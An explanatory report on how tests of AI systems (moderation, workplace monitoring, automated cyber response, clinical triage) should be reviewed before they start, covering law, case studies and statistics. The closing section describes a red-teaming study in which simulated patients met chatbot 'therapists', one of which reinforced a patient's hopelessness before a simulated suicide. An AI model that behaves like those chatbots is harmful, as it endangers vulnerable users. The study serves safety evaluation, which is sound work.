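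A team with a new moderation tool could begin in communities whose moderators volunteer to test it. The tool would only flag posts for moderators, not remove them, and a general notice would tell members about the test without revealing enough to help spammers. But moderators can't consent for everyone. Someone whose posts they often remove may not trust them, and the target of a threat may not belong to the community. The platform should let authors appeal to someone outside the community and take reports from non-members.

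This approach works less well on services without volunteer moderators, or for a tool that a company wants to apply to billions of posts at once. Oversight of those tests depends mainly on the company's own review and on the law.

### Risk assessment before launch

The strongest legal duty is in the European Union's Digital Services Act. Article 34 requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess risks, including those to users' rights, children, elections and public safety. They must do this at least once a year, and before they launch any function "likely to have a critical impact" on those risks. The assessment must examine their content moderation systems.

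The Act doesn't define exactly what counts as critical. A routine update to a spam filter presumably doesn't, but a switch from human review to automatic removal of hate speech very likely does. A live test of that switch can affect millions of people, so the company should do the assessment before the test rather than wait for the full launch.

The company assesses itself and doesn't need anyone's permission to proceed. It has to reduce the risks it finds, keep the documents for at least three years and pay for an independent audit each year. The European Commission can demand the documents and fine the company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. These rules give the company good reason to take the assessment seriously, but an outsider may not see it until months after the test.

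The quality of internal reviews therefore matters a great deal, and Meta has been automating its own. *Meta plans to replace humans with AI* (Allyn and Bond, 2025), an NPR report, describes internal documents under which AI would handle up to 90% of the company's risk assessments. A product team would fill in a questionnaire and usually get an "instant decision". Human review would no longer be the default, and the team would decide whether to request it. Zvika Krieger, a former Meta director of responsible innovation, pointed out that most product managers and engineers aren't privacy experts and that Meta judges them partly on how fast they launch products.

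Meta replied that it was automating only "low-risk decisions", that people still handled "novel and complex issues" and that it audited the automated decisions. But the documents showed that it was also considering automation for AI safety, risks to young people and violent content. Its European headquarters in Ireland would keep handling decisions about EU users. *Meta Lays Off Risk Employees As Technology Takes Over Jobs* (Shibu, 2025) reported that Meta cut jobs in its risk division in October 2025 because technology could do the routine work.

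Protti (2026), Meta's chief compliance and privacy officer for products, writes in *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review* that Meta conducts tens of thousands of reviews a year, and that AI usually does a first pass, which experts double-check. This is a reasonable way to handle so many reviews, and software that reads every proposal may well catch problems that a tired person would miss. But the experts see the AI's answer before they form their own, which exposes them to automation bias. Meta could measure this bias by having some experts review a random sample of projects without the AI's answer and comparing the results.

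The most important decision in such a system is whether a project counts as low-risk, because that determines whether a person looks at it closely. A product team under pressure to launch shouldn't decide this for its own moderation tool, and neither should an AI that relies on the team's questionnaire. Any tool that will remove people's posts without a human check should go to a reviewer outside the product team who can refuse the live test.

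## What should come before tests of workplace monitoring and cyber response?

Employers and security teams usually treat tests of new software as part of running the organisation, often under the label of quality improvement, so research ethics committees seldom see the plans. Workplace monitoring software records how people work, and may score them or flag some of them to a manager. Cyber response software scans for signs of an attack, then disconnects computers or locks accounts. A wrong flag from either can hurt someone who had no say in the test, so another form of review has to take the committee's place.

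### Why an employee's consent is weak

Suppose a manager asks a team of eight to try software that logs their keystrokes. Anyone may refuse, but the manager will know who did, and also decides shifts and pay rises. *Data protection and monitoring workers* (2023), guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), says consent counts only if workers have a genuine choice and can withdraw without suffering for it. The ICO considers consent "not usually appropriate" at work because people are likely to feel they have to agree.

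British employers therefore usually need another legal basis. The most flexible is "legitimate interests", which requires them to weigh their reasons for monitoring against the workers' interests and rights. A worker can object, but the employer can refuse if it has compelling reasons. The worker then has to complain to the regulator or go to court.

The same problem weakens the consent that the EU AI Act requires for real-world tests of high-risk systems. If the employer collects the signatures, it's doubtful that anyone consented freely. An outside body could ask for consent instead, and tell the employer only how many people agreed. In a team of eight, the employer could still work out who refused unless the software is on every computer and collects data only from those who agreed.

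Asking is still worthwhile, because people who refuse often have reasons the employer should hear. But consent can't be the main protection.

### What monitoring does to workers

Ravid and colleagues (2022) pooled 94 samples with more than 23,000 people in *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Electronic Performance Monitoring on Work Outcomes*. They found no evidence that electronic monitoring improves performance, but found that it increases stress. Workers viewed monitoring more favorably when employers were open about it and intruded less.

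*Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table* (Aloisi and De Stefano, 2026) cites a recent study by the EU agency Eurofound that links algorithmic performance monitoring with job strain, exhaustion and conflict between work and family. The link doesn't prove that monitoring causes these problems, since employers may monitor jobs that were already stressful.

Workers also don't always react to unfavourable treatment by software. In *Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation* (2025), 382 people repeatedly tried to make an iron pickaxe in the video game Minecraft while a manager's avatar watched them. After each ten-minute attempt, the manager rated their work and set their pay. AI evaluation led to lower pay, but people stayed just as motivated. A short game with small sums at stake is very different from a job. Still, an employer that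 judges a pilot only by complaints or morale could miss a loss of pay, so it should also compare ratings and pay.

A silent trial also protects workers less than it protects patients. Even if an employer hides a monitoring tool's scores from managers, workers know that software is recording them, and the recording itself can cause stress. Recording them secretly would avoid that stress only by deceiving them. The employer should therefore start with records it already holds lawfully for this purpose, and treat any new recording as a consequential test.

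Continuous monitoring also gives each worker many chances to be wrongly flagged. If a tool wrongly flags 1% of honest workers each week, and the errors fall at random, an honest worker has about a 39% chance (1 − 0.99⁵⁰) of at least one false flag in 50 weeks.

The errors probably won't be random. The British regulator gives the example of an employer that measures how long people spend in its case management software. Some workers do certain tasks outside that software as an adjustment for a disability, so the tool would consistently mark them down. A colleague who knows how the team divides its work could quickly point this out.

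### Impact assessments in Britain

Before any monitoring that is likely to put people's interests at high risk, a British employer must carry out a data protection impact assessment, a written analysis of the risks and how to reduce them. The ICO's examples of high risk include logging keystrokes, using workers' biometric data, and monitoring that could cost someone money, such as performance management. The employer should also ask workers or their union for their views early in planning, or record why it didn't.

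If the assessment finds a high risk that the employer can't reduce, the employer must consult the regulator before going ahead. No other step requires an outsider to look at the plan. The employer decides whether the remaining risk is high enough to require consultation, so an employer that wants to avoid the delay has a reason to conclude that it isn't.

Between July and September 2026, the British government asked whether it should go further. Its *Workplace monitoring technologies* (2026) sets out three options: guidance, a statutory code, or a legal duty to consult and negotiate with workers' representatives. If an employer unreasonably ignored the code, an employment tribunal could adjust compensation by up to 25%, but only after a worker had won a case about something else, such as unfair dismissal. A duty to consult would apply before the monitoring starts, so it is the only option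 that would reliably protect people during a pilot.

The government also notes that employers often introduce monitoring gradually, through pilots, updates and added features, so it may be unclear when they have to consult. The simplest answer would be to require consultation for the first pilot and for any later change that lets managers use the data for a new purpose.

### German works councils

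German employees can elect a works council to represent them, and its powers over monitoring are much stronger. Under the Works Constitution Act, which the Federal Ministry of Justice publishes in English, the council has a right of co-determination over the introduction and use of technology "designed to monitor the behaviour or performance" of employees. The employer must get the council's agreement, not just consult it. If the two sides disagree, a conciliation committee decides, and its decision replaces an agreement. German courts apply this right to any technology capable of monitoring people, even if the employer bought it for something else.

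The employer must also tell the council about plans to use AI early enough for the council's objections to make a difference. If the council has to assess an AI system, the employer pays for outside expert advice. The council doesn't have to prove that it needs this advice, because the Act treats it as necessary.

Many councils hardly use these rights. Krzywdzinski and Wotschack (2026), in *The Growing Use of AI in the Workplace*, report on a 2025 survey of 440 German companies with works councils, including interviews with council members at 233 of them. About half the councils (53%) were involved in introducing new technology, but only 35% took part in planning it, when changes are easiest. Just 17% had used the right to an expert. The easier route to an expert depends on what counts as AI, and in 28% of cases the council and management disagreed about that.

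Pilots are a typical source of conflict where managers don't regularly involve the council. The two sides argue about how long a pilot should last, whether to bring in outside experts, how to handle the data and whether the system will measure performance. The length matters because a pilot without an end date can turn into routine use without anyone approving it.

Consultation can also improve the software. Milanez's *Exploring win-win outcomes of algorithmic management* describes an OECD experiment in three German manufacturing firms. Workers, managers and works council members tried a simulated management system and discussed how to change it. They agreed on a design they believed would keep the productivity gains and make the jobs better. It is unknown whether the design would have done so in a real factory, but workers could object to the system before it could affect their jobs.

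A works council is a party to the dispute, not a neutral judge, and it speaks for current employees. Someone else has to consider job applicants and customers whose calls the software records. Many workplaces also have no council.

### What EU law bans, and what employers must disclose

Since February 2025, the EU AI Act has banned AI that infers people's emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. An employer therefore can't pilot software that judges from call centre workers' voices whether they are cheerful, even if every worker agrees. The European Commission interprets the ban as covering only inferences from biometric data, such as faces and voices, so software that judges someone's mood from the wording of their emails falls outside it. Tiredness doesn't count as an emotion, so the ban doesn't cover a system that warns a drowsy lorry driver.

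For monitoring that the Act allows but classes as high-risk, the European Commission's *Article 26* requires employers to inform affected workers and their representatives before using the system. The Omnibus amendment delays this duty until December 2, 2027. The European Commission's *Recital 92* states that existing national and EU duties to inform or consult workers still apply regardless.

Telling workers about a system protects them much less than bargaining with them over it. Aloisi and De Stefano argue that workers who hear about a system shortly before it is installed have no real influence over it. They want employers to assess risks to health, equality and autonomy beforehand, and to be required to suspend harmful systems. They also point out that a system can comply with every privacy rule and still set unreasonable targets.

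### How a union shaped an AI pilot in California

*Navigating Collective Bargaining Barriers to the Implementation of AI Scribe Technology* (Wright, Seaters and DeLemos, 2026) describes in detail the bargaining that took place before a test. The University of California Davis health system wanted nurse practitioners and physician assistants to use Abridge, an AI tool that records appointments and drafts the notes. The unions saw that managers could use the recordings to watch or discipline staff, even though Abridge isn't a monitoring tool.

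State law required the university to negotiate with the unions before changing working conditions. The health system agreed to make the tool optional, train staff, delete recordings after 30 days, and not use the recordings to monitor employees. The two sides then agreed on an 11-week pilot with 15 clinicians in the summer of 2025, with three feedback sessions.

No IRB reviewed the pilot, because the health system classed it as performance improvement. A committee of lawyers, senior doctors and other managers approved and monitored it instead. The committee knew the organisation well but wasn't independent of it.

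The negotiations produced real protections that an IRB might not have thought of, such as the promise about monitoring. But the promise's exception for policy violations that came to the employer's attention could cover a lot. The unions might have asked for a list of violations that would justify listening to a recording, and for a say in each case.

The pilot itself provided much weaker evidence. Clinicians using the tool averaged 6 minutes per note, compared with 14 for colleagues outside the pilot, but most of those colleagues worked in other specialties and nobody had measured either group beforehand. Nobody checked whether the notes were accurate. The vendor wrote and analysed the staff survey, and the health system never saw the questions. Wright and colleagues acknowledge these flaws.

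The unions raised no further concerns, and the health system offered the tool to all its outpatient clinicians in these roles. Bargaining had settled how the employer could treat its staff, but not whether the notes were safe for patients, who had to agree to each recording and took no part in the negotiations. An employer could keep the bargaining and add an independent reviewer for the people it leaves out.

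For a true monitoring tool, the agreement should also bar managers from using scores for pay or discipline during the pilot, and let workers see and correct their own scores. The employer should measure stress before and during the pilot, compare the results with those of a similar team outside it, and delete the data on an agreed date. It should also name the manager who is accountable for mistakes. In an OECD survey of more than 6,000 mid-level managers in six countries, the problem managers reported most often with management software was unclear accountability for wrong decisions.

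### Security software that acts by itself

Security tools monitor workers too, because they examine logins, emails and file transfers. An employer that collects these data to catch intruders shouldn't quietly reuse them to judge who works hardest. In the German survey, 55% of companies were using or piloting AI in their IT departments, for purposes such as monitoring networks or helping programmers. For everyone else, the bigger risk is what some security tools do after they detect a possible threat.

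If a program behaves suspiciously, a cyber response tool may isolate the computer, which cuts it off from everything except the security team. It may also lock someone's account, block traffic to an outside address or quarantine a file. Security teams let tools do this automatically because an attack can spread to hundreds of machines before the person on call has logged in. Since no person decides each case, reviewers need to examine the team's earlier decision about what the tool may do alone.

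The harm from a false alarm depends on which machine the tool isolates. A receptionist whose computer is cut off may lose an hour's work. If the tool isolates the server that sends laboratory results to the wards, doctors may have to treat patients without those results. At a water company, operators could lose the screens they use to monitor the pumps while the pumps keep running.

The formula for alert thresholds given earlier shows why one setting can't suit every machine. If leaving an infected office laptop connected does 50 times as much harm as wrongly isolating a healthy one, the tool should isolate the laptop when the chance of infection is above about 2%. If wrongly isolating the laboratory server does four times as much harm as leaving it connected while infected, the threshold is 80%. Security staff can estimate the chance of infection, but they need a nurse or a laboratory manager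 to tell them what a disconnection would do.

False alarms can also hit many machines at once. In April 2010, an update to McAfee's antivirus software caused it to flag a normal Windows file as a virus and quarantine it, which made computers restart repeatedly. Some hospitals in Rhode Island stopped treating emergency patients who didn't have serious injuries and postponed some operations. An average error rate would not have shown this risk, because the same mistake happened on many machines on the same day.

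### The Menlo Report

*The Menlo Report*, which the US Department of Homeland Security published in 2012, adapts the Belmont principles to research on computers and networks and adds a fourth. It's advice and not law, and it was meant for researchers, but a hospital could use it to review a pilot of automatic isolation:

- **Respect for persons** includes people who aren't the subjects of the research but whom it affects. The hospital would have to consider patients, even though the tool only examines computers.
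- **Beneficence**, the weighing of harms and benefits, means that the team would list what stops working when each type of machine goes offline, and plan how to restore it.
- **Justice**, the fair sharing of burdens, means that a hospital shouldn't try the tool first at its poorest clinic because the staff there are least likely to complain.
- **Respect for law and public interest** requires researchers to check the law, be open about their methods and results, and answer for what they do. The hospital would report wrongful isolations, including embarrassing ones.

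The first principle addresses a weakness in ordinary ethics review, which focuses on human subjects. Research on a network may harm people who are several steps away from anything the researchers interact with.

### The University of Minnesota's Linux study

In 2020, two computer scientists at the University of Minnesota tested whether the maintainers of Linux, an operating system used on most of the world's servers, would notice deliberately flawed changes to its code. They submitted a few under false names. They said they told the maintainers about the flaws before any of the changes could become part of Linux.

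The researchers hadn't asked their IRB beforehand because they thought they were studying a process and not people. When the board later considered the project, it agreed that this wasn't research on human subjects. That decision is debatable, since the researchers deceived real people and recorded whether those people spotted the flaws.

In April 2021, a leading maintainer banned contributions from the university after receiving other faulty changes from it. Volunteers then rechecked 435 earlier changes from people at the university. Most were fine, but 39 still needed fixing. The researchers apologised and withdrew their paper.

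The study harmed maintainers who lost time and colleagues at the university who had done nothing wrong, and it could have harmed anyone who used Linux. Even if the IRB had counted the maintainers as subjects, its rules would have directed it to weigh the risks to them but not to the other two groups. A reviewer using the Menlo principles would have asked about all three. The researchers could also have asked a few senior maintainers for permission and kept the details from everyone else, as companies do when they test their staff with fake scam emails.

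### CrowdStrike's outage

On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to computers that used its software to detect attacks. About 8.5 million Windows machines crashed, according to Microsoft's estimate, disrupting airlines, banks and hospitals around the world. The software failed while receiving new information about what to look for. No attacker was involved, and the software hadn't raised a false alarm.

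CrowdStrike already released new versions of its main software in stages, but it sent the smaller, more frequent updates to its detection rules to all customers at about the same time. A program that checked these updates had a bug and passed a faulty one.

If CrowdStrike had sent the update to 0.1% of those machines and waited an hour, roughly 8,500 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. Waiting leaves everyone else without the new protection for that hour, which matters if an attack is already spreading but is a minor drawback for most updates. CrowdStrike later introduced staged release for these updates and gave customers more control over when they receive them.

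A new version of an AI model should go out the same way, because it can change which machines the tool isolates. The first group should include every common type of computer, but no machine that is essential to a ward or control room. A hospital's main server and its backup should never be in the same group.

CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but this didn't repair most of the machines that had already crashed. Many couldn't stay on long enough to download a fix, so technicians had to repair them one at a time. Automatic isolation carries a similar danger. If staff can reverse it only over the network, they can't do so once the tool has cut off the computers they would use. Before a pilot, responders should isolate a few machines at an agreed time and measure how long it takes to reconnect them.

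### What a practice network leaves out

Security teams can first try a tool on a practice network, a copy where they can stage attacks without affecting live systems. Like other simulations, it is better at revealing faults than at proving safety. It usually leaves out things such as an undocumented old scanner, a yearly payroll run that looks like data theft, or a night nurse who logs in on a colleague's computer because their own is broken.

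An exercise also contains too little ordinary activity. Suppose a tool wrongly reacts to 1 in 10,000 harmless events. In an exercise with 1,000 harmless events, it has a 90% chance of making no such mistake. On a hospital network with a million harmless events a day, it would make about 100 a day.

The next step is therefore to run the tool on the real network with its automatic actions switched off. The tool records what it would have isolated or locked, and responders check each case with someone from the affected department. Responders should see warnings immediately, unlike in a strict silent trial, because hiding evidence of a real attack would be reckless. The trial should last long enough to include month-end accounts, a software update and a busy weekend.

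### Which automatic actions to allow

After that trial, responders and the people who depend on the machines can agree on what the tool may do alone. For a hospital, the rules might look like this:

| Action | Suggested rule for the pilot |
|---|---|
| Isolate an ordinary office computer | Approve in advance; a responder checks within 15 minutes |
| Lock an ordinary staff account | Approve in advance, with a phone line that can restore access day and night |
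| Block an outside address | Approve in advance for a few hours, except for essential suppliers such as an outside laboratory |
| Isolate a computer used in patient care | A responder decides together with the person in charge of the ward |
| Switch off a medical device, delete data or lock the emergency accounts | Forbid the tool from doing this |

A utility could use the same rules, with the control room in place of the ward. In both settings, the tool also needs a limit on how many machines it can isolate in an hour without a person's approval. A limit of 20 would have little effect on everyday false alarms, but it would contain a mistake like McAfee's.

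A serious drawback of the limit is that a fast attack could infect 500 machines while the tool waits for permission. A hospital that can't keep a responder on call at night may reasonably choose a higher limit for office computers. The same risk is a much weaker reason to remove the limit on machines used in patient care, because disconnecting all of them at once could do as much harm as the attack.

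The security team shouldn't approve these rules by itself, because managers will blame it for a missed attack more readily than for a delayed blood test. In a hospital, a senior clinician from outside the team should be able to refuse the pilot or switch the tool back to giving advice only. The tool should also switch back automatically if it delays anyone's care or reaches its hourly limit without a confirmed attack.

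## How should reviewers use simulation results when deciding whether a test may start?

Before the simulation, reviewers should decide which harms it must test for and what counts as a pass, and afterwards they should judge the results. If a team consults them only at the end, it has already chosen the cases and the scoring, and a high score may not measure what the reviewers need to know.

Suppose a hospital wants to pilot an AI tool that reads a nurse's notes and suggests how urgently each patient needs care. Its developers simulate 300 emergencies, and the tool never rates one as able to wait. But the simulation included no ordinary patients, so it doesn't show how often the tool would rate them as emergencies. A triage nurse who saw the plan beforehand would have asked for several hundred ordinary cases too, and a limit on how many of them the tool may rate as emergencies.

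### Planning before the simulation

Setting the pass mark early also makes it harder to adjust the results. Suppose the tool had missed two of the 300 emergencies, and the developers then dropped both cases as ambiguous. They may sincerely believe the cases were ambiguous, but they probably wouldn't have looked for ambiguity in cases the tool got right. Having three nurses agree on the correct answers beforehand removes the need to argue about them later.

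The plan should also require the team to report every run. A tool that misses 1% of emergencies has about a 5% chance of catching all of them in a set of 300. If the team tries ten equally flawed versions, each on new cases, the chance that at least one gets a perfect score is about 40%. Reusing the same cases is worse, because developers can fix each miss until none are left. Someone outside the team should therefore keep back a final set of cases that the developers never see.

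Some published guidance already starts review before a system is finished. *Developing a Framework for Self-regulatory Governance in Healthcare AI Research* describes South Korean guidance with six stages, the first of which is a preliminary ethics review before researchers create a dataset. *Streamlining IRB review of AI human subjects research (AIHSR)* recommends that the research ethics committee check, while developers are still training the system, that the data represent the people the system is meant for. According to the paper, protecting privacy isn't enough at this stage.

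Early reviewers can help set limits on errors even though the system will change. *Clinical deployment environments* points out that an algorithm, unlike a drug, has no fixed active ingredient, so nobody can declare it effective once and for all. But a missed heart attack is a serious error whichever version makes it, and the hospital can decide how many misses it would accept before anyone has written the software. The early review doesn't have to approve the system, because the second review judges a particular version.

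The early decisions may still be wrong, for example if the simulation reveals a harm that nobody expected. The team should be able to change the plan before running the final cases, as long as it records the reason. Reviewing twice also takes more time, though an experienced committee member and a triage nurse could probably do most of the early work in an afternoon.

### What 300 clean results show

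If there are no misses in 300 unrelated cases, the 95% upper bound on the miss rate is about 1%. This is the highest miss rate still reasonably compatible with seeing no misses. The calculation uses a shortcut called the rule of three, which divides 3 by the number of cases, as in the earlier calculation for the Kenyan trial.

*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* recommends a formula that allows other levels of confidence. A hospital that wanted to be 99% confident would get an upper bound of about 1.5%.

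The 300 cases may contain less information than they seem to. If the developers wrote 50 stories and reworded each one six times, the tool may treat all six versions alike. The hospital then has closer to 50 independent cases, and the upper bound rises to 6%. This worry is realistic because the simulated patients in the Oxford trial were far too uniform.

The bound is also weaker for any subgroup of patients. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, an article on drug safety, notes that the rule of three also works for subgroups. If only 40 of the 300 emergencies involved patients who speak little English, the upper bound for those patients is 7.5%.

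When a study reports no harmful events, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* suggests asking how thoroughly the researchers looked, and how many patients they followed and for how long. The first question also applies to simulations. If a language model graded the tool's answers and recognised only half of the misses, the upper bound on the miss rate would be 2% instead of 1%.

### What to expect in a pilot

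The hospital proposes a pilot of 2,000 patients and expects about 100 of them to be emergencies. If the simulation represents real patients well, the tool should miss at most about one emergency on average. A second miss wouldn't prove the simulation wrong, because at a true miss rate of 1%, there is a 26% chance of two or more misses.

But the rule of three applies only to patients like the simulated ones. Real patients may leave out the most important symptom, and nurses may write hurried notes. If the real miss rate is 5%, the hospital should expect five misses in 100 cases, and may not notice the problem for a while.

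| Emergencies so far | Patients so far | Chance of no misses if the true rate is 1% | Chance of no misses if it is 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 400 | 82% | 36% |
| 60 | 1,200 | 55% | 5% |
| 100 | 2,000 | 37% | 0.6% |

A check after 20 emergencies could reveal a very poor tool, but a tool that misses 5% of emergencies would still catch all 20 more than a third of the time. A clean record after 60 emergencies is fairly good evidence that the miss rate is below 5%. A pilot of only 400 patients would therefore be too small to be reassuring, even though a smaller pilot sounds more cautious.

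The full pilot still couldn't confirm the simulated result. If the tool missed none of 100 real emergencies, the upper bound on its miss rate would be 3%. To lower that bound to 1%, the hospital would need 300 real emergencies with none missed, which would take about 6,000 patients. Collecting these cases in a silent trial would be safer.

Drug researchers plan studies the same way. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting* describes a painkiller study that aimed to enrol 1,250 patients. If none had liver problems, the researchers could be 95% confident that the true rate was below 2.4 per 1,000. They expected a few liver problems anyway, so they included comparison groups. A triage test needs a comparison too, because nurses miss some emergencies even without software. A tool that misses 5% would be an improvement in a department where nurses miss 8%, but only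 if the tool and the nurses don't tend to miss the same patients.

### Double-checking and stopping rules

It is safest for the nurse to rate each patient before seeing the tool's rating, and for the patient to get the more urgent of the two. The tool's misses then delay care only if the nurse misses the emergency too. If the tool misses five emergencies and nurses catch 80% of them, one patient waits too long. If nurses see the tool's rating first and automation bias reduces their catch rate to 40%, three patients wait too long. Even 80% may be optimistic, because an emergency the tool misses is probably hard for a nurse to recognise as well.

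Double-checking also helps the hospital count the misses. But if the nurse and the tool both classify a patient as able to wait, a mistake will go unnoticed unless someone follows up. The plan should include a phone call to the patient or a check of hospital records within a few days. Otherwise, the pilot could appear to have had no misses because they went undetected.

In a department with 100 patients a day, the first 20 emergencies arrive in about four days, and because of this delay some misses may not have come to light by then. At each interim check, the hospital should stop using the tool on new patients until it has finished following up the earlier ones. It should also hold its first check earlier than the Kenyan trial's safety board, which first met after 1,000 patients, because this tool has never been used on anyone.

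The reviewers then have to decide how many misses should pause the pilot.

| Pause after | Chance of a pause within 100 emergencies if the true rate is 1% | If it is 5% |
|---|---|---|
| The first miss | 63% | 99% |
| The second miss | 26% | 96% |
| The third miss | 8% | 88% |

Pausing after the first miss would interrupt most pilots of a tool that is as good as the hospital hoped. Waiting for the third would let about one in eight tools with a 5% miss rate finish the pilot without a pause. Pausing after the second miss seems reasonable, with an immediate pause for any miss that leads to death or serious injury. A one-in-four chance of an unnecessary pause is acceptable because a pause lets someone read the cases and need not end the pilot.

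### The four possible decisions

After the simulation, the reviewers can refuse the test, ask for more simulation, allow a silent trial or allow a limited pilot.

| Decision | When it would suit the triage tool |
|---|---|
| Refuse | The tool misses obvious emergencies and the developers can't fix it, or the hospital has nobody to check its ratings |
| Ask for more simulation | The 300 cases were 50 reworded stories, left out an important group or included no ordinary patients |
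| Allow a silent trial | The cases were varied and the result was clean, but nobody has compared it with results from real patients |
| Allow a limited pilot | The silent trial also went well, and the hospital has arranged double-checking, follow-up and a stopping rule |

If the hospital has only simulation results, reviewers should approve a silent trial. If the tool misses 5% of real emergencies, a silent trial that includes 300 of them would reveal about 15 misses, and the tool's advice could not have made any of those cases worse. A silent trial also requires preparation. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* says the committee should ask whether the software is legally a medical device, and the team must check for bias between groups. The team must also document how the software handles deliberately difficult inputs before the next stage. For a triage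 tool, these could include contradictory notes or a missing blood pressure.

More simulation helps if the earlier cases were poor or too few, but it can't show whether simulated patients resemble real ones. Reviewers may be tempted to keep asking for more because it seems cautious. After 3,000 simulated cases without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate would be 0.1%, but it would still apply only to patients like the simulated ones.

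Going straight to a pilot is easier to justify if a silent trial is impractical, or if current care is so poor that people would die because of the delay. The double-checking then matters even more, because it is the main protection if the simulation was too easy.

### Two published procedures

*When Is It Safe to Introduce an AI System Into Healthcare?* (Allen, Wilkinson and Savulescu, 2026) offers a decision procedure for hospitals. The hospital first asks whether there is a reasonable scientific case for using the system. It then looks for practical, ethical and legal obstacles, such as old equipment or biased data. Finally, it weighs the risks against the expected benefits and puts the system into one of three classes.

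- **Minimal risk** covers systems that add no risk beyond what current practice accepts. The hospital can introduce them without a research ethics committee and monitor the results.
- **Moderate risk** requires committee approval, human oversight and a study that compares the system with current care, such as a randomised trial.
- **High risk** requires the same approval and oversight, but starts with smaller studies of safety and usefulness.

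If the risks outweigh the benefits, the hospital rejects the system. If the benefits clearly outweigh the risks, the hospital considers using it. If it's unclear which is greater, the hospital asks a wide range of experts, including people from other countries and with different values. It rejects the system if they agree that it shouldn't be used, but may go ahead if they reasonably disagree with each other, a situation that resembles equipoise.

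Allen and colleagues put language models that judge urgency in emergency departments in the moderate-risk class. The triage tool would therefore need committee approval, which is sensible. But moderate-risk systems can go to a comparative trial without the earlier tests that high-risk systems need. The hospital may require a silent trial when it assesses the scientific case, but it doesn't have to. The Toronto kidney tool did no better than chance in its first silent trial, which shows why a triage tool should have one too.

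The procedure calculates risk by multiplying the probability of harm, its severity and the uncertainty of the estimates, so weak evidence makes a system look riskier. It calculates expected benefit the same way, so weak evidence also makes the benefit look larger. Allen and colleagues can't have intended this, and a hospital should lower its estimate of the benefit when the evidence is poor. The team deliberately set no numerical limits for the three classes, so two hospitals could classify the same tool differently.

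Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *RISED*, provide the numbers that Allen and colleagues leave out. RISED is a set of automated tests for models that give yes-or-no predictions, run on past records that the developers held back. The tests check whether:

- trivial changes, such as different units, alter the decisions;
- the model works equally well for different groups;
- many decisions change when the hospital moves the alert threshold;
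- the software is fast and its explanations are consistent.

A further test compares the scores with an independent measure of need. It doesn't count towards a pass, because the result depends heavily on which measure the team picks.

The most useful idea in RISED is its "inconclusive" verdict. For its main measures, RISED calculates a range of plausible values. The model passes if the whole range is within the limit, fails if the whole range is outside it, and otherwise gets an inconclusive result. Suppose the hospital had set a maximum miss rate of 2%. By the same logic, no misses in 300 cases would be a pass, because the upper bound is 1%. No misses in 100 cases would be inconclusive, because the upper bound is 3%. Two misses in 300 would also be inconclusive, because the upper bound is just over 2%. Reviewers who can only choose between pass and fail would probably pass all three.

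In records of 99,492 hospital stays by people with diabetes, trivial changes altered only 0.04% of one model's decisions. But its ranking accuracy (AUROC) differed by 0.26 between the best and worst groups, exceeding the limit of 0.05, which an overall score would not have shown.

Some of RISED's limits are debatable. It fails a model if more than 10% of decisions change as the threshold moves between 10% and 90%. A threshold change that large is supposed to change who gets flagged, so a sensible model can fail this test. Bellibatlu and colleagues describe their limits as starting points, and they haven't tested the method with hospitals that were about to introduce a tool. They say the results can help show whether a model is ready for a silent trial, but can't authorise one.

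A hospital could use RISED for the technical part of Allen and colleagues' procedure, but reviewers would still need to decide about consent, human oversight and acceptable harm. Other frameworks wouldn't cover everything RISED leaves out. *Evaluation Frameworks for Clinical AI* (2026) reviewed 46 frameworks and found that only 11.4% both required validation on independent data and considered study design quality. Human oversight was the ethical principle they covered least often, at 24.4%.

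### When an update needs a fresh review

The hospital's 300 clean cases apply only to the version that produced them. If the developers replace the underlying model after 60 emergencies in the pilot, only the remaining 40 test the new version. Even if it misses none of them, the upper bound on its miss rate is 7.5%. Combining the two versions' pilot results would give a more reassuring bound of 3%, but that figure wouldn't apply to either version.

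*Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* recommends locking a model against changes before its silent trial. It also recommends that the plan for a later trial state how the team will handle updates. If an outside company hosts the model, the hospital needs a contract that bars the company from replacing the model without notice.

A change should go back to the reviewers if it could alter the tool's ratings, the patients it rates or the chance that someone catches a mistake. Such changes include a new model, a different alert threshold, extending the tool to children, and letting nurses see the tool's rating before they form their own. Correcting a spelling mistake doesn't need a review, but moving a warning to another part of the screen might, because nurses may stop noticing it.

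Reviewers can approve some updates in advance. They might let the team fix a fault without another meeting if the new version passes all the old cases and 300 new ones, and then runs silently for two weeks. But if there is an urgent safety problem, the team should switch the tool off first and discuss the repair afterwards.

Allen and colleagues also want hospitals to keep checking a system's risk class, because an update could move it from minimal to moderate or high risk. That is a good principle, but there is little evidence on how to apply it. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* found few direct studies of how organisations monitor, change and retire their models.

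### Can people judge a system from simulation results?

Reviewers can use simulation results only if they understand them. Steenstra, Pedrelli and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Risks of Large Language Models in Mental Health Support*, gave simulation results to the kinds of people who might have to decide whether a test may start. The study is an example of red teaming, which means deliberately looking for ways to make a system fail.

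The researchers created 15 simulated patients with alcohol problems and offered them up to four weekly sessions with one of six "therapists". Three were versions of ChatGPT and Gemini, and one was the popular "Psychologist" character on Character.AI. The other two, included for comparison, were a deliberately harmful chatbot and an official booklet about drinking. A language model played the patients, kept track of feelings such as hopelessness, and invented what happened to them between sessions. The simulation produced 369 sessions.

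The Character.AI "Psychologist" went along with a simulated patient who felt like a broken tool, and predicted that the patient would break again. The simulated patient then died by suicide. ChatGPT led to 362 harmful outcomes when given detailed therapy instructions and 217 when given almost none, so a developer can't assume that such instructions make a chatbot safer.

Nine people then explored the results on an interactive dashboard: three mental health professionals, two AI engineers, two red teamers and two policy experts. They had five minutes per task to study the data and two minutes to answer questions such as whether a system was safe enough for a patient. On average, they rated the dashboard 4.04 out of 5 for usefulness and trustworthiness.

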